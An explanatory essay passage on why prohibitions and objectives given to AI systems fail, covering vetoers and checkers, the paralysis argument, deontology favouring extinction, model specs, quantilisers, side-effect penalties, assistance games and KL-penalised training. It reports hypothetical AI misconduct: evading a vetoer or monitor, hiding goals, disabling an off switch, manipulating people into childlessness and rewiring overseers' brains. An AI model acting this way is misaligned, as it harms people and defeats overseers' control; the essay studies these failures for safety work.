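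Barrington describes two ways to train such a machine. One is to penalise it for taking too much risk even when things turn out well, as when the dangerous headache pill happens to cure the patient. The other is to build it in two parts, a maximiser that looks for high-scoring actions and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn what the vetoer will block and stop suggesting it. But it could also learn which harmful actions the vetoer misses, as Redwood's contractors did with the injury classifier. Barrington accepts that the wording of a ban matters, and gives the example of a machine that is not allowed to kill but makes people so miserable that they kill themselves.

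### Blocking whatever might break the rule

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more cautious kind of vetoer in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A separate AI, trained to explain and predict but not to pursue goals, would check each action before another AI could take it. It would identify the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold.

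This would stop the cancer AI from releasing its virus. The checker doesn't have to decide whether the AI or the virus does the killing. The AI is plausibly responsible for what it releases, and on that interpretation the release would almost certainly break the rule.

The same caution could block the cure, because if "do not kill" might plausibly cover any death that would not otherwise have happened, the checker has to stop a medicine that saves a future murderer. The proposal therefore moves much of the difficulty from defining killing to deciding which definitions are plausible. That may be an easier question, since people can agree that a definition is silly without agreeing on the right one. The threshold still lets small risks accumulate over many actions. The checker would also pass Russell's childless plan if the only rule was about killing, since the plan kills nobody under any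 ordinary definition.

Bengio and his colleagues say more research is needed on whether the checker could guarantee safety, especially if the AI it watches hides its goals. They also propose that the checker reject requests that rest on contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions, because its probability estimates are unreliable in those cases and a capable AI might exploit them.

### The paralysis argument

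The ambulance at least has a good chance of never killing anyone. But in *The paralysis argument* (2019), the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that even an ordinary drive to the supermarket probably leads to deaths.

Driving to the shop to buy milk slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person also delays others, and the changes spread through later generations. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Over a long enough time, the trip to buy milk leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and presumably prevents about as many.

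Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for helping someone else as much. On this view, the deaths and the rescues don't cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling magic dice that kill someone on a high roll, save someone on a low one, and pay a dollar either way. Most people who hold this view would refuse to roll the dice.

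Suppose the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The total is 1,000 − 2,000, or −1,000. Someone who stays at home merely allows some people to die and others to live, and if these count equally, the total is zero. So staying at home is better, and the same argument applies to nearly everything else a person could do. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the moral principles behind it.

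The argument is even stronger for a machine that directs traffic for a whole country. If its ban covers every death its actions lead to, neither a threshold nor Barrington's rounding will help, because the expected number of deaths is far too large to ignore.

One reply is that nobody can be responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what makes a consequence unforeseeable. If a consequence is unforeseeable when its probability is below some fixed level, then a person could ignore a risk just under that level, whether it is a risk of killing one person or a million.

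An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator is doing something wrong, even though the dictator chooses to use them and could have bought them elsewhere. This is a problem for another reply, that the later deaths result from other people's choices. A long and obscure chain of causes is no excuse either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. A volunteer who presses the button on top, knowing that this will leave somebody in the front row dead, has killed that person however complicated the box is.

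The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports a reply from David O'Brien based on the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that someone intends, or uses as a means, as worse than harm they only foresee. Shoppers don't intend the distant deaths or need them to get their milk, so the doctrine permits them to go shopping. But the post notes that most people also want to forbid some unintended harm, such as driving over one person on the way to rescue five. An AI that manages the climate and is banned only from intended killing could spray the sky with a chemical that poisons a million people, as long as the spray would work just as well without the deaths.

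D'Alessandro prefers a reply by Unruh (2023). *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* explores the view that if an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, driving to the shop is fine because nobody can name a person whose prospects it worsens, whereas releasing a virus worsens everybody's prospects.

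This seems the most useful reply for a machine, because it gives the machine something it can check without predicting the next thousand years. It doesn't settle the ambulance case, since pedestrians on the route face a slightly higher risk. The programmers would still have to decide how much extra risk to allow.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way out is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the long-term future. On this view, an action's expected benefits to the future can outweigh the deaths it causes. Whatever its merits for people, this duty would be dangerous to teach a powerful machine, because it would replace a restriction on the machine's actions with a goal that covers the entire future.

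### When moral rules favour extinction

Giving the machine a whole moral theory instead of a single ban might not avoid these problems. D'Alessandro argues that several standard versions of *deontology*, a family of theories on which some actions are wrong even if they have good results, could lead a powerful machine to try to end the human race. These theories look like a good choice for AI because many of them have strong rules against harming people.

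A machine that counts harm for much more than benefit could conclude that having children is wrong, because every child will feel pain as well as pleasure. Suppose the machine counts pain ten times as heavily as pleasure, and a typical life contains five units of pleasure for every unit of pain. Most people would consider such a life very good, but the machine scores it 5 − 10, or −5, and so counts having the child as a net harm.

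The machine might respond only by declining to help anyone have children. But it may also have a duty to make sure it does no wrong in the future. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other planets and create enormous numbers of new people. If it wants to minimize its own wrongdoing over time, killing the roughly 8 billion people alive now may look much better to it than helping to create 10^23 more.

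A machine that may not commit any serious wrong now, even to prevent worse later, would need a milder method. D'Alessandro suggests it might sterilise everyone painlessly, if its rules allowed that, or persuade people to stop having children, which almost any moral theory allows. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. This is the same childless plan as in Russell's example, but the machine reaches it through a moral principle about avoiding harm rather than a goal about carbon dioxide.

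Some philosophers see nothing wrong with extinction if people choose it freely. D'Alessandro replies that people are not well placed to choose freely during a campaign by an extremely persuasive machine with a strong interest in the outcome. He compares such a choice to suicide under social pressure, which can be a tragedy even if it is voluntary in some sense.

He finds similar problems in two other kinds of deontology. *Contractualism* judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and many versions forbid serious harm without consent. Since nobody can consent to being born, a contractualist machine might also object to births. If it was certain of its reasoning, it might dismiss everyone who disagreed as unreasonable. Other philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one. Some of them would use a lottery weighted by the numbers to choose between saving a small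 group and a large one. In a choice between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, that lottery would give extinction a one in three chance.

Most people who hold these theories would probably conclude that their theory was wrong if they discovered that it recommended human extinction. D'Alessandro worries that nobody can count on a machine to do the same. His argument assumes a machine that follows one contested theory to its conclusion and has the power to act on it. The argument is also weaker against a plain ban on killing, which doesn't weigh the pains and pleasures of people who don't exist yet.

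The point about future actions does affect the plain ban, though. A machine told "Make sure that you never kill" could justify killing one person today to keep itself from killing ten tomorrow. The wording "Don't take any action that kills" avoids this because it applies to each action when the machine takes it.

D'Alessandro recommends putting safety ahead of morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. They also can't be sure that a machine has learned the right moral principles or applies them correctly. He still thinks it is worth teaching machines to behave morally, and he thinks safety need not come first when, for instance, five lives are weighed against a huge improvement in human life.

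He is less hopeful about ways to make a deontological machine safe. Counting harm only twice as heavily as benefit would give the child's life above a score of 5 − 2, or 3, so births would be acceptable. But the closer the two weights get, the closer the theory comes to simply seeking the best results. Adding absolute safety rules to the theory raises all the problems about risk and can produce contradictions. If the machine believes that promoting childlessness is the only way to do its duty, and a safety rule forbids this, it isn't clear what it should do.

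### What developers tell their models

The leading AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents set a few absolute limits and leave most harms to the model's judgement.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic says it uses "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Such a rule restricts what Claude itself does rather than giving it a goal to pursue, so Claude can satisfy it by refusing to take part and doesn't have to hunt for people who might be planning an attack. People may still die if they depend on the model, for example to run a hospital's power supply, and it refuses, but refusing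 would not break a rule of this form.

Limiting the ban to killing humanity as a whole also avoids much of the trouble with small risks. An ambulance run has no realistic chance of wiping out the human race, so a machine could refuse any action with more than a minuscule risk of doing that and still drive. But the narrower ban doesn't cover an action that might kill one person or a hundred. Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles in cases outside the hard constraints. It says firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly.

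Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's main general-use models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the *Model Spec* (2025). In the October 2025 version, the company commits to the principle that its models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as genocide, terrorism and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. This too is a restriction, and a model that refuses to help complies with it.

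OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, one of which is harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the document describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. The boundaries work as restrictions, and weighing the consequences requires judgement. A machine that instead took the name as a goal, and tried to minimise all harm everywhere, might well choose the curfew and the cameras.

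OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which are the ones the absolute limits leave open.

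Russell's childless plan kills nobody, and whether it disempowers humanity depends on how one interprets "disempower". OpenAI's value of human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, counts against manipulating people into childlessness. But a model would first have to classify its actions as manipulation, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish manipulation from very skilful, honest persuasion.

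## Do the bad outcomes depend on a machine that optimises without limit?

In most of these stories, the machine takes the highest-scoring plan it can find, however strange. Designers could change how the machine chooses plans instead of adding more prohibitions. How much this would help depends on how likely the terrible plan was to begin with and how hard the machine pushes for a high score. Yudkowsky's story of the burning building is a useful example because its device works only by changing probabilities.

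### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, but it contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and tosses a coin, the pump keeps resetting time until the coin lands heads, and the owner sees only that toss.

The owner can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails only 1 per cent, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. If the owner asks for something too improbable, the pump breaks down before that outcome occurs.

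The man in the wheelchair can't tell the pump in English to save his mother. Instead, he holds up her photograph so that its scanners can find her, and he makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. A gas explosion that kills her satisfies these settings because it throws her body away from the centre.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would make the owner want to press it. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The button rules out only futures in which he presses it, so the pump can still produce an outcome he regrets if something stops him from pressing it.

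He could rule out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. A fall that breaks his mother's neck would still meet the pump's conditions, because she would be outside and the building would be in one piece.

### How likely was the explosion?

One reader objected in the comments that the story ignores how likely each outcome was beforehand. People get out of burning buildings with help far more often than explosions throw them out. The pump only reruns events, so the reader argued that it would tend to grant a wish in a way that was already likely, and that only a wish for something very improbable should be dangerous. The reader suggested that a wish for the mother to be 100 metres away within five seconds might well blow up the building, but that the same wish with a limit of 20 minutes would probably save her.

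An example with invented numbers illustrates when this objection works. Suppose a rescue has a prior chance of 1 in 10, and an explosion that throws her clear has a prior chance of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that each outcome has a weight for how readily the pump lets it stand, with the rescue's weight set at 1. Multiplying each outcome's prior chance by its weight gives the odds between the two outcomes.

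| Wish | Rescue | Explosion | Favoured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is outside | 0.1 | 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001 | Rescue, 10,000 to 1 |
| She is far away, which gives the explosion a weight of a million | 0.1 | 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 | Explosion, 100 to 1 |
| The same, but she must live | 0.1 | 0.00000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.01 | Rescue, 10 to 1 |
| She must live, and the explosion has a weight of a billion | 0.1 | 0.00000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 | Explosion, 100 to 1 |

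The last two rows assume that 1 in 1,000 of these explosions leaves her alive, though injured, and that she survives every rescue.

Without the rule that she must live, the explosion becomes the more likely outcome once its weight passes 10,000. Adding the rule raises that threshold to 10 million. A ban on death therefore helps a great deal under moderate pressure, but under strong enough pressure the pump still produces the rare explosion that she survives. In the extreme case, a machine always takes the top-scoring outcome, and the prior chances make no difference as long as they are above zero.

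The Regret Button works in the same way. If the man can press it after 999 of every 1,000 explosions, the button undoes those 999 and makes an explosion 1,000 times less likely to be in the final outcome. The one that remains is the one in which the falling beam stops him from pressing it.

Weak optimisation makes bizarre disasters unlikely, but it doesn't protect against ordinary ones. The explosion in Yudkowsky's story needs strong optimisation. In another of his examples, the pump's owner has a machine that spits out money and wants as much as possible, and the pump gives ten times the weight to an outcome with ten times as much money. Suppose it weighted distance the same way, and a rescue started out 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that threw the mother ten times as far as a rescuer would carry her. The explosion would get only ten times the weight, so a rescue would still be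 1,000 times as likely. The mother might instead fall from the building and break her neck. People do fall from burning buildings, so this outcome might be nearly as likely as a rescue, and a wish for her to be outside doesn't favour either.

Another reader replied that the pump would draw from whatever outcomes the laws of physics leave open over the next few minutes, not from anybody's expectations about fires. If physics leaves very little open, a fire engine that isn't already on its way has almost no chance of arriving, and a tiny rise in temperature that starts a chain reaction might be more likely. Others answered that brains are also sensitive to small disturbances, so one might just as easily send the firefighters out sooner, or it might corrupt the pump's sensors. Nobody in the discussion could calculate which was most likely.

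One participant concluded that if the device draws from such an inhuman distribution, the device is at fault, not the wish. The reader who had raised the point about physics largely agreed, but expected advanced AI to search in quite inhuman ways too. So it matters which plans an AI starts from and how far its training or search moves it away from them.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a machine called a quantiliser that limits this pressure directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. The machine starts from a distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do each one. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top part, for instance the top 10 per cent.

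A 10 per cent quantiliser draws all its choices from a tenth of the original distribution, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. Taylor proves that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the machine drew from the whole distribution. For a 1 per cent quantiliser, the limit is 100 times. In the burning building, a 10 per cent quantiliser could raise the chance of the explosion from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 10,000.

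For Russell's climate system, the starting distribution might be the plans that human climate officials would propose. Suppose one in a million of those plans would end human births, and that this plan scores highest. A 10 per cent quantiliser would choose it at most once in 100,000 decisions, and a 1 per cent quantiliser at most once in 10,000. But a quantiliser that picked only from the top millionth would choose it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, warns that lowering the percentage seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

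*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Officials' proposals are a reasonable choice for the climate, but they have not restored the preindustrial atmosphere so far, and even the best tenth may not. If harmful proposals are fairly common among them, the quantiliser may make those up to ten times as common.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they make repeated decisions. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision adds up to about 9.5 per cent over 1,000 independent decisions, much as the ambulance's small risks add up.

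A quantiliser might also build another machine that does maximise. MIRI expects it to avoid this if handing over to a maximiser counts as bizarre in its starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* expresses more doubt, because a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its own method in the machines it builds. The risk seems to depend on whose behaviour the starting distribution is based on. Engineers routinely write programs that maximise something, so building a maximiser wouldn't be unusual in a distribution based on engineers.

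### Penalties for side effects

A quantiliser avoids unusual actions whether or not they do any damage. Other researchers have tried to measure the damage, without listing everything people care about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the machine's reward:

total = task reward − β × distance from a baseline

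The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A robot that can walk around a vase saves only a little time by breaking it, so a modest penalty is enough to change its route. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid that, but a penalty allows it if the reward for the omelette outweighs it.

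The choice of baseline matters a lot. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, a customer is about to eat a dish at the end of a conveyor belt. The machine has to prevent this if it wants the world to stay as it was, so it takes the dish off the belt.
- **What would have happened if the machine had never acted.** A machine earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without it, so it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.
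- **What would happen if the machine did nothing at this step.** This baseline avoids both problems, because each action counts once, when the machine takes it.

A climate system with the first baseline might try to stop people from dying or having children, since both change the world. A system with the second might restore the atmosphere, receive its reward and then release the carbon dioxide again.

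The distance needs a definition too. A simple one asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once a vase is broken there is no way back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking 99 more costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*:

distance = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*))

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the machine could get from *x* to *s*. It is 1 if the machine is already at *s* and 0 if it can never get there. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty keeps rising.

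*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose, compares goals instead of states. The designers give the machine a set of extra goals, and for each action it adds up how much its ability to achieve them would change:

penalty = sum over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the best long-run score the machine could still get on goal *i*. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in one of their gridworlds. Breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many different goals, probably including the one the designers meant to specify.

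The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A machine that hides so that nobody can switch it off becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' agent still disabled its off switch, because it compared only the immediate effects of each action, and the shutdown came later.

Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the step-by-step baseline, both measures avoided the faults they tested for. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so they couldn't calculate it exactly in anything much larger than a gridworld. "Do nothing" can also be a poor standard. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so the car isn't penalised for spilling coffee on the seats when its actions are compared with doing nothing.

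The climate plans from the earlier table show how sensitive the result is to β. Persuading everyone to stay childless scored 130, sedation 120 and clean energy 100. Suppose the first two each have a side effect of 60, because they rule out so many futures, and clean energy has a side effect of 20, because it rebuilds much of the economy. With β at 1, the totals are 70, 60 and 80, so the system chooses clean energy. With β at 0.5, they are 100, 90 and 90, and the system goes back to the childless plan. With β above 5, every plan scores below zero, so the system does nothing.

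Persuasion is also hard to measure with such a penalty. Each conversation changes little, and the loss of future generations comes decades later. Most of Turner and colleagues' agents looked nine steps ahead, but a climate system would have to look ahead about a century and predict the decisions of billions of people.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that carry out tasks such as writing software. Weaker models or other evaluators score each action the agent proposes, and the further these scores are from those of a cautious default action, the larger the penalty. While the agent works, the method strengthens the penalty after a harmful outcome and weakens it after a safe one. In the experiments, this kept the rate of violations close to the target users had set, even when the agent had been deliberately misaligned.

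The guarantee covers the average rate of harm over a long run, which suits code changes that a reviewer can reject or undo. It would help much less against the childless plan, because the system would learn it had been too lenient only after the harm was visible, and by then there might be no later decisions to correct.

### Machines that ask first

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes changing the machine's goal so that it pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person knows what they want and a robot tries to provide it without knowing what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them based on what the person does, says and leaves alone.

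An order is then evidence of what someone wants, but not proof. Interviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell describes a robot that hears Midas ask for everything to turn to gold. It asks "Are you sure?", mentions his food, drink and relatives, and offers to turn only the things he points at to gold.

A simple calculation shows why the climate system would ask first. Suppose it estimates a 95 per cent chance that people would welcome a plan, which would gain 10 points, and a 5 per cent chance that they would hate it, which would lose 100. Going ahead without asking gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 points on average. If the system asks first and drops the plan when people object, it avoids the possible loss and the average rises to 9.5. The same reasoning gives it no motive to disable its off switch, since people reaching for the switch is evidence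 that the plan is bad.

This depends on people answering sensibly. If they wrongly turned down 60 per cent of good plans, asking would be worth only 3.8 points, and the system would estimate that going ahead was better. Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems. For example, a machine that assumed every chess move was deliberate would conclude that a player who lost had wanted to lose.

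Russell says that the favourable results also depend on assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs. If the climate system initially assigned zero probability to people caring about having descendants, it could never learn otherwise, whatever the evidence.

The childless plan is especially hard for this design to handle because it works by changing what people want. Russell notes that a machine might gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and asks whether it should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Most people would reject the plan before the campaign but might sincerely approve of it after a successful one. A system that asked people at the start and accepted their answer would do no harm, but one that gave equal weight to their later answer could have a reason to begin the campaign.

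### How far does training move today's models?

The quantiliser is the closest of these designs to how companies train language models. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Many training recipes have added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of outputs moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

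Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on training language models, derives what this kind of training aims at:

new chance of an output ∝ old chance × e^(reward / *c*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and *c* is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula multiplies a prior chance by a weight, as the Outcome Pump does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) likewise treats the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence for updating it. The paper shows that maximising reward without the penalty makes the distribution collapse.

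The exponential makes the pressure very sensitive to *c*. If the explosion earns one point more than a rescue, it gets a weight of about a million when *c* is 0.072 and about a billion when *c* is 0.048. The larger weight was enough to defeat the ban on death.

Some developers have removed the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. His own team also dropped it after finding that a small penalty made training failures less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes still limit how far the model can move from the version that generated the latest training examples, but that version also changes during training.

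Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged, because the model learns from its own outputs and so mostly reinforces things it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2026) that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model. Supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, can move it much further from the original.

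*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83 per cent of positions with a method that had no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent with a more restrictive method. The improvement came from the few positions that did change. When the team put a small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers, performance fell back to the original level. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point by this measure and still reach a very different conclusion.

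In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Yang also counted the problems that a trained model solved but its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, and subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5 per cent of them.

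If training often made one-in-100,000 answers the most likely ones, as the pump does with the explosion, many more of these problems should have appeared. So the pressure looks moderate for these models. However, they were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yang cites other work in which longer training did expand what a model could solve. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the same disagreement among researchers. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training with a KL penalty can be understood as redistributing probability among outputs the model could already produce.

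That is reassuring only if the model's original distribution is safe, since a quantiliser needs a trusted starting point. Human writing includes propaganda, fraud and plans for murder. It also includes Russell's climate story, so a language model could come up with the childless plan without searching beyond what people have written. A KL penalty might also stay low while the model carried out the plan, because a campaign against parenthood could consist entirely of ordinary, well-written sentences.

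Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a more general reason for doubt. They proved that keeping an advanced agent close to a base model that predicts what a trusted agent would do doesn't reliably control it. A model that has seen only some of the trusted agent's behaviour can't rule out strange actions in new situations. It gives those actions some probability, so a capable agent can take them while staying close to the model. The researchers say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though they found signs of a related problem when they trained a language model. They suggest replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

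Lambert says developers worry less about the KL penalty now partly because many reward models through automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These checks are harder to exploit than a learned estimate of what people like. But an accurate check can still measure the wrong thing, as a carbon dioxide reading would for the climate system.

The recipes Lambert describes don't include a general penalty for side effects in the world or Russell's kind of uncertainty. They treat the reward as given, whether it comes from a checker or from a model of people's preferences. A language model trained this way may still learn to ask before it acts, but it learns this because asking earned a reward, and it may not ask when going ahead would have earned more.

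## Would a machine clever enough to do this misunderstand the order?

People often object that the machine is too clever to make such a mistake. To talk everyone out of having children, Russell's climate system would need to understand people's hopes and fears deeply. Surely, the objection goes, it would then realise that nobody who asked it to repair the atmosphere wanted the human race to die out. Even a child could work out most of the many conditions left unsaid in "Cure cancer without killing anyone".

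*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes an early version of this objection. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and, once it is powerful enough, covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

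### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, turned the objection into a full argument. The nanny of the title is an AI with the job of making humans happy. It decides to put everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argues that no such machine could exist:

1. Only an extremely intelligent machine could force this plan on everybody, because people would stop a lesser one.
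2. A machine that intelligent knows its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities contain errors. It also has to cut its searches short when it runs out of resources.
3. It has overwhelming evidence that the drip is one of these errors. Everyone is protesting, and its programmers tell it that a design fault has led it to a plan they never intended.
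4. It can go ahead only if its design makes it treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. The machine must therefore know that it is fallible and act as if it were infallible, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore argues that if the nanny can ignore such a glaring inconsistency, it has presumably ignored others throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Loosemore expects a machine with this fault to notice it early and redesign itself.

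Loosemore blames the stories on an old picture of AI as a logic engine, with explicit statements about the world, explicit goals and a single number for how good each outcome is. The alternative is a system of many small parts that keep adjusting to one another. Many considerations shape each of its decisions, so no single badly worded goal can ruin everything. Loosemore noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, but that the world's roughly seven billion people were already examples of the other kind.

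### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The third step of this argument treats a false belief and a wrong objective as the same fault. Suppose the nanny believes that the dopamine drip makes people feel wonderful, when it actually makes them sick. Their protests are then evidence that the belief is false, and an intelligent machine would revise it. But if the drip does feel wonderful, the protests don't count against that belief. They show that the programmers chose the wrong objective, and the machine can fully agree that they did.

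A commenter on Loosemore's longer essay argued that a superintelligent machine could understand what people want and still not act on it. Suppose the programmers write a definition of benevolence, B001, and set the machine to maximise it, but people turn out to want something else, B002. The machine would notice the difference but, under B001, would have no reason to switch to B002. Loosemore replied that the commenter was only repeating the standard story without answering the paper's case against it.

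Another critic, commenting on the essay's section *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denied that the story needs the doctrine. In this critic's reading of Yudkowsky, the AI listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it carries on because its goal never included doing what they want.

Suppose the drip produces 100 points of pleasure and ordinary kindness produces 60. If the machine's objective counts only pleasure, the probability that the programmers meant something else doesn't affect the score. The drip scores 40 points higher even if the machine is certain that nobody wanted it.

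Now suppose the objective is to do what the programmers meant. Kindness is worth 60 either way, while the drip is worth 100 if they meant pleasure and −1,000 if they didn't. The drip's expected score is

100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 100 − 1,100*q*

This drops below 60 once *q* exceeds about 3.6 per cent, and a day of worldwide protest would push *q* close to 100 per cent. The two machines can have identical beliefs about people, but only the one whose objective is to do what its programmers meant will stop.

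*Superintelligence FAQ* compares the machine to people who use contraception. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex because sex leads to children. People understand this and use condoms anyway, because they have a desire for sex, not a desire to carry out evolution's plan. This is a problem for Loosemore, because the seven billion people he cites as examples of sensible intelligence include those who use contraception.

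The comparison with evolution shows that a mind can understand why it has its desires without adopting the purpose behind them. It is a poor guide to how often this will happen in machines, because engineers can tell a machine what they want and correct it when it pursues something else, at least while it is weak enough for them to retrain it. Evolution has no intentions and could not do either with people.

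Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the reply its best-known wording, "the genie knows, but doesn't care," in a 2013 essay. He has since taken credit for the phrase but not for the idea. The essay also considers why programmers can't just tell a machine to replace its goals with better ones once it is clever enough to work them out. They would have to write that instruction at the beginning, before they fully understood what they wanted. If they made a mistake in it, the machine would keep acting on the mistake even after becoming clever enough to see it.

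### Could the machine simply ask?

To prevent this, Loosemore would add "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want and intervenes when the two don't match. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that if the machine's preferences include making the programmers as satisfied as possible with its code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the code. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't ask permission first. He thinks the story works only because Yudkowsky has ranked efficiency above every other instruction without saying so, and a designer could just as easily rank it near the bottom.

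They seem to have different instructions in mind. One is the goal of satisfying the programmers, which an AI could easily meet by altering their brains. The other is a restriction, to ask before acting, which applies to brain surgery as much as to dopamine drips. This restriction would probably stop the nanny, whose plan depends on one conspicuous act. It would do less to stop Russell's climate system, which could carry out its plan through billions of ordinary conversations. The system can't ask about every sentence, so somebody has to specify which decisions are important enough to raise and how fully it must describe them.

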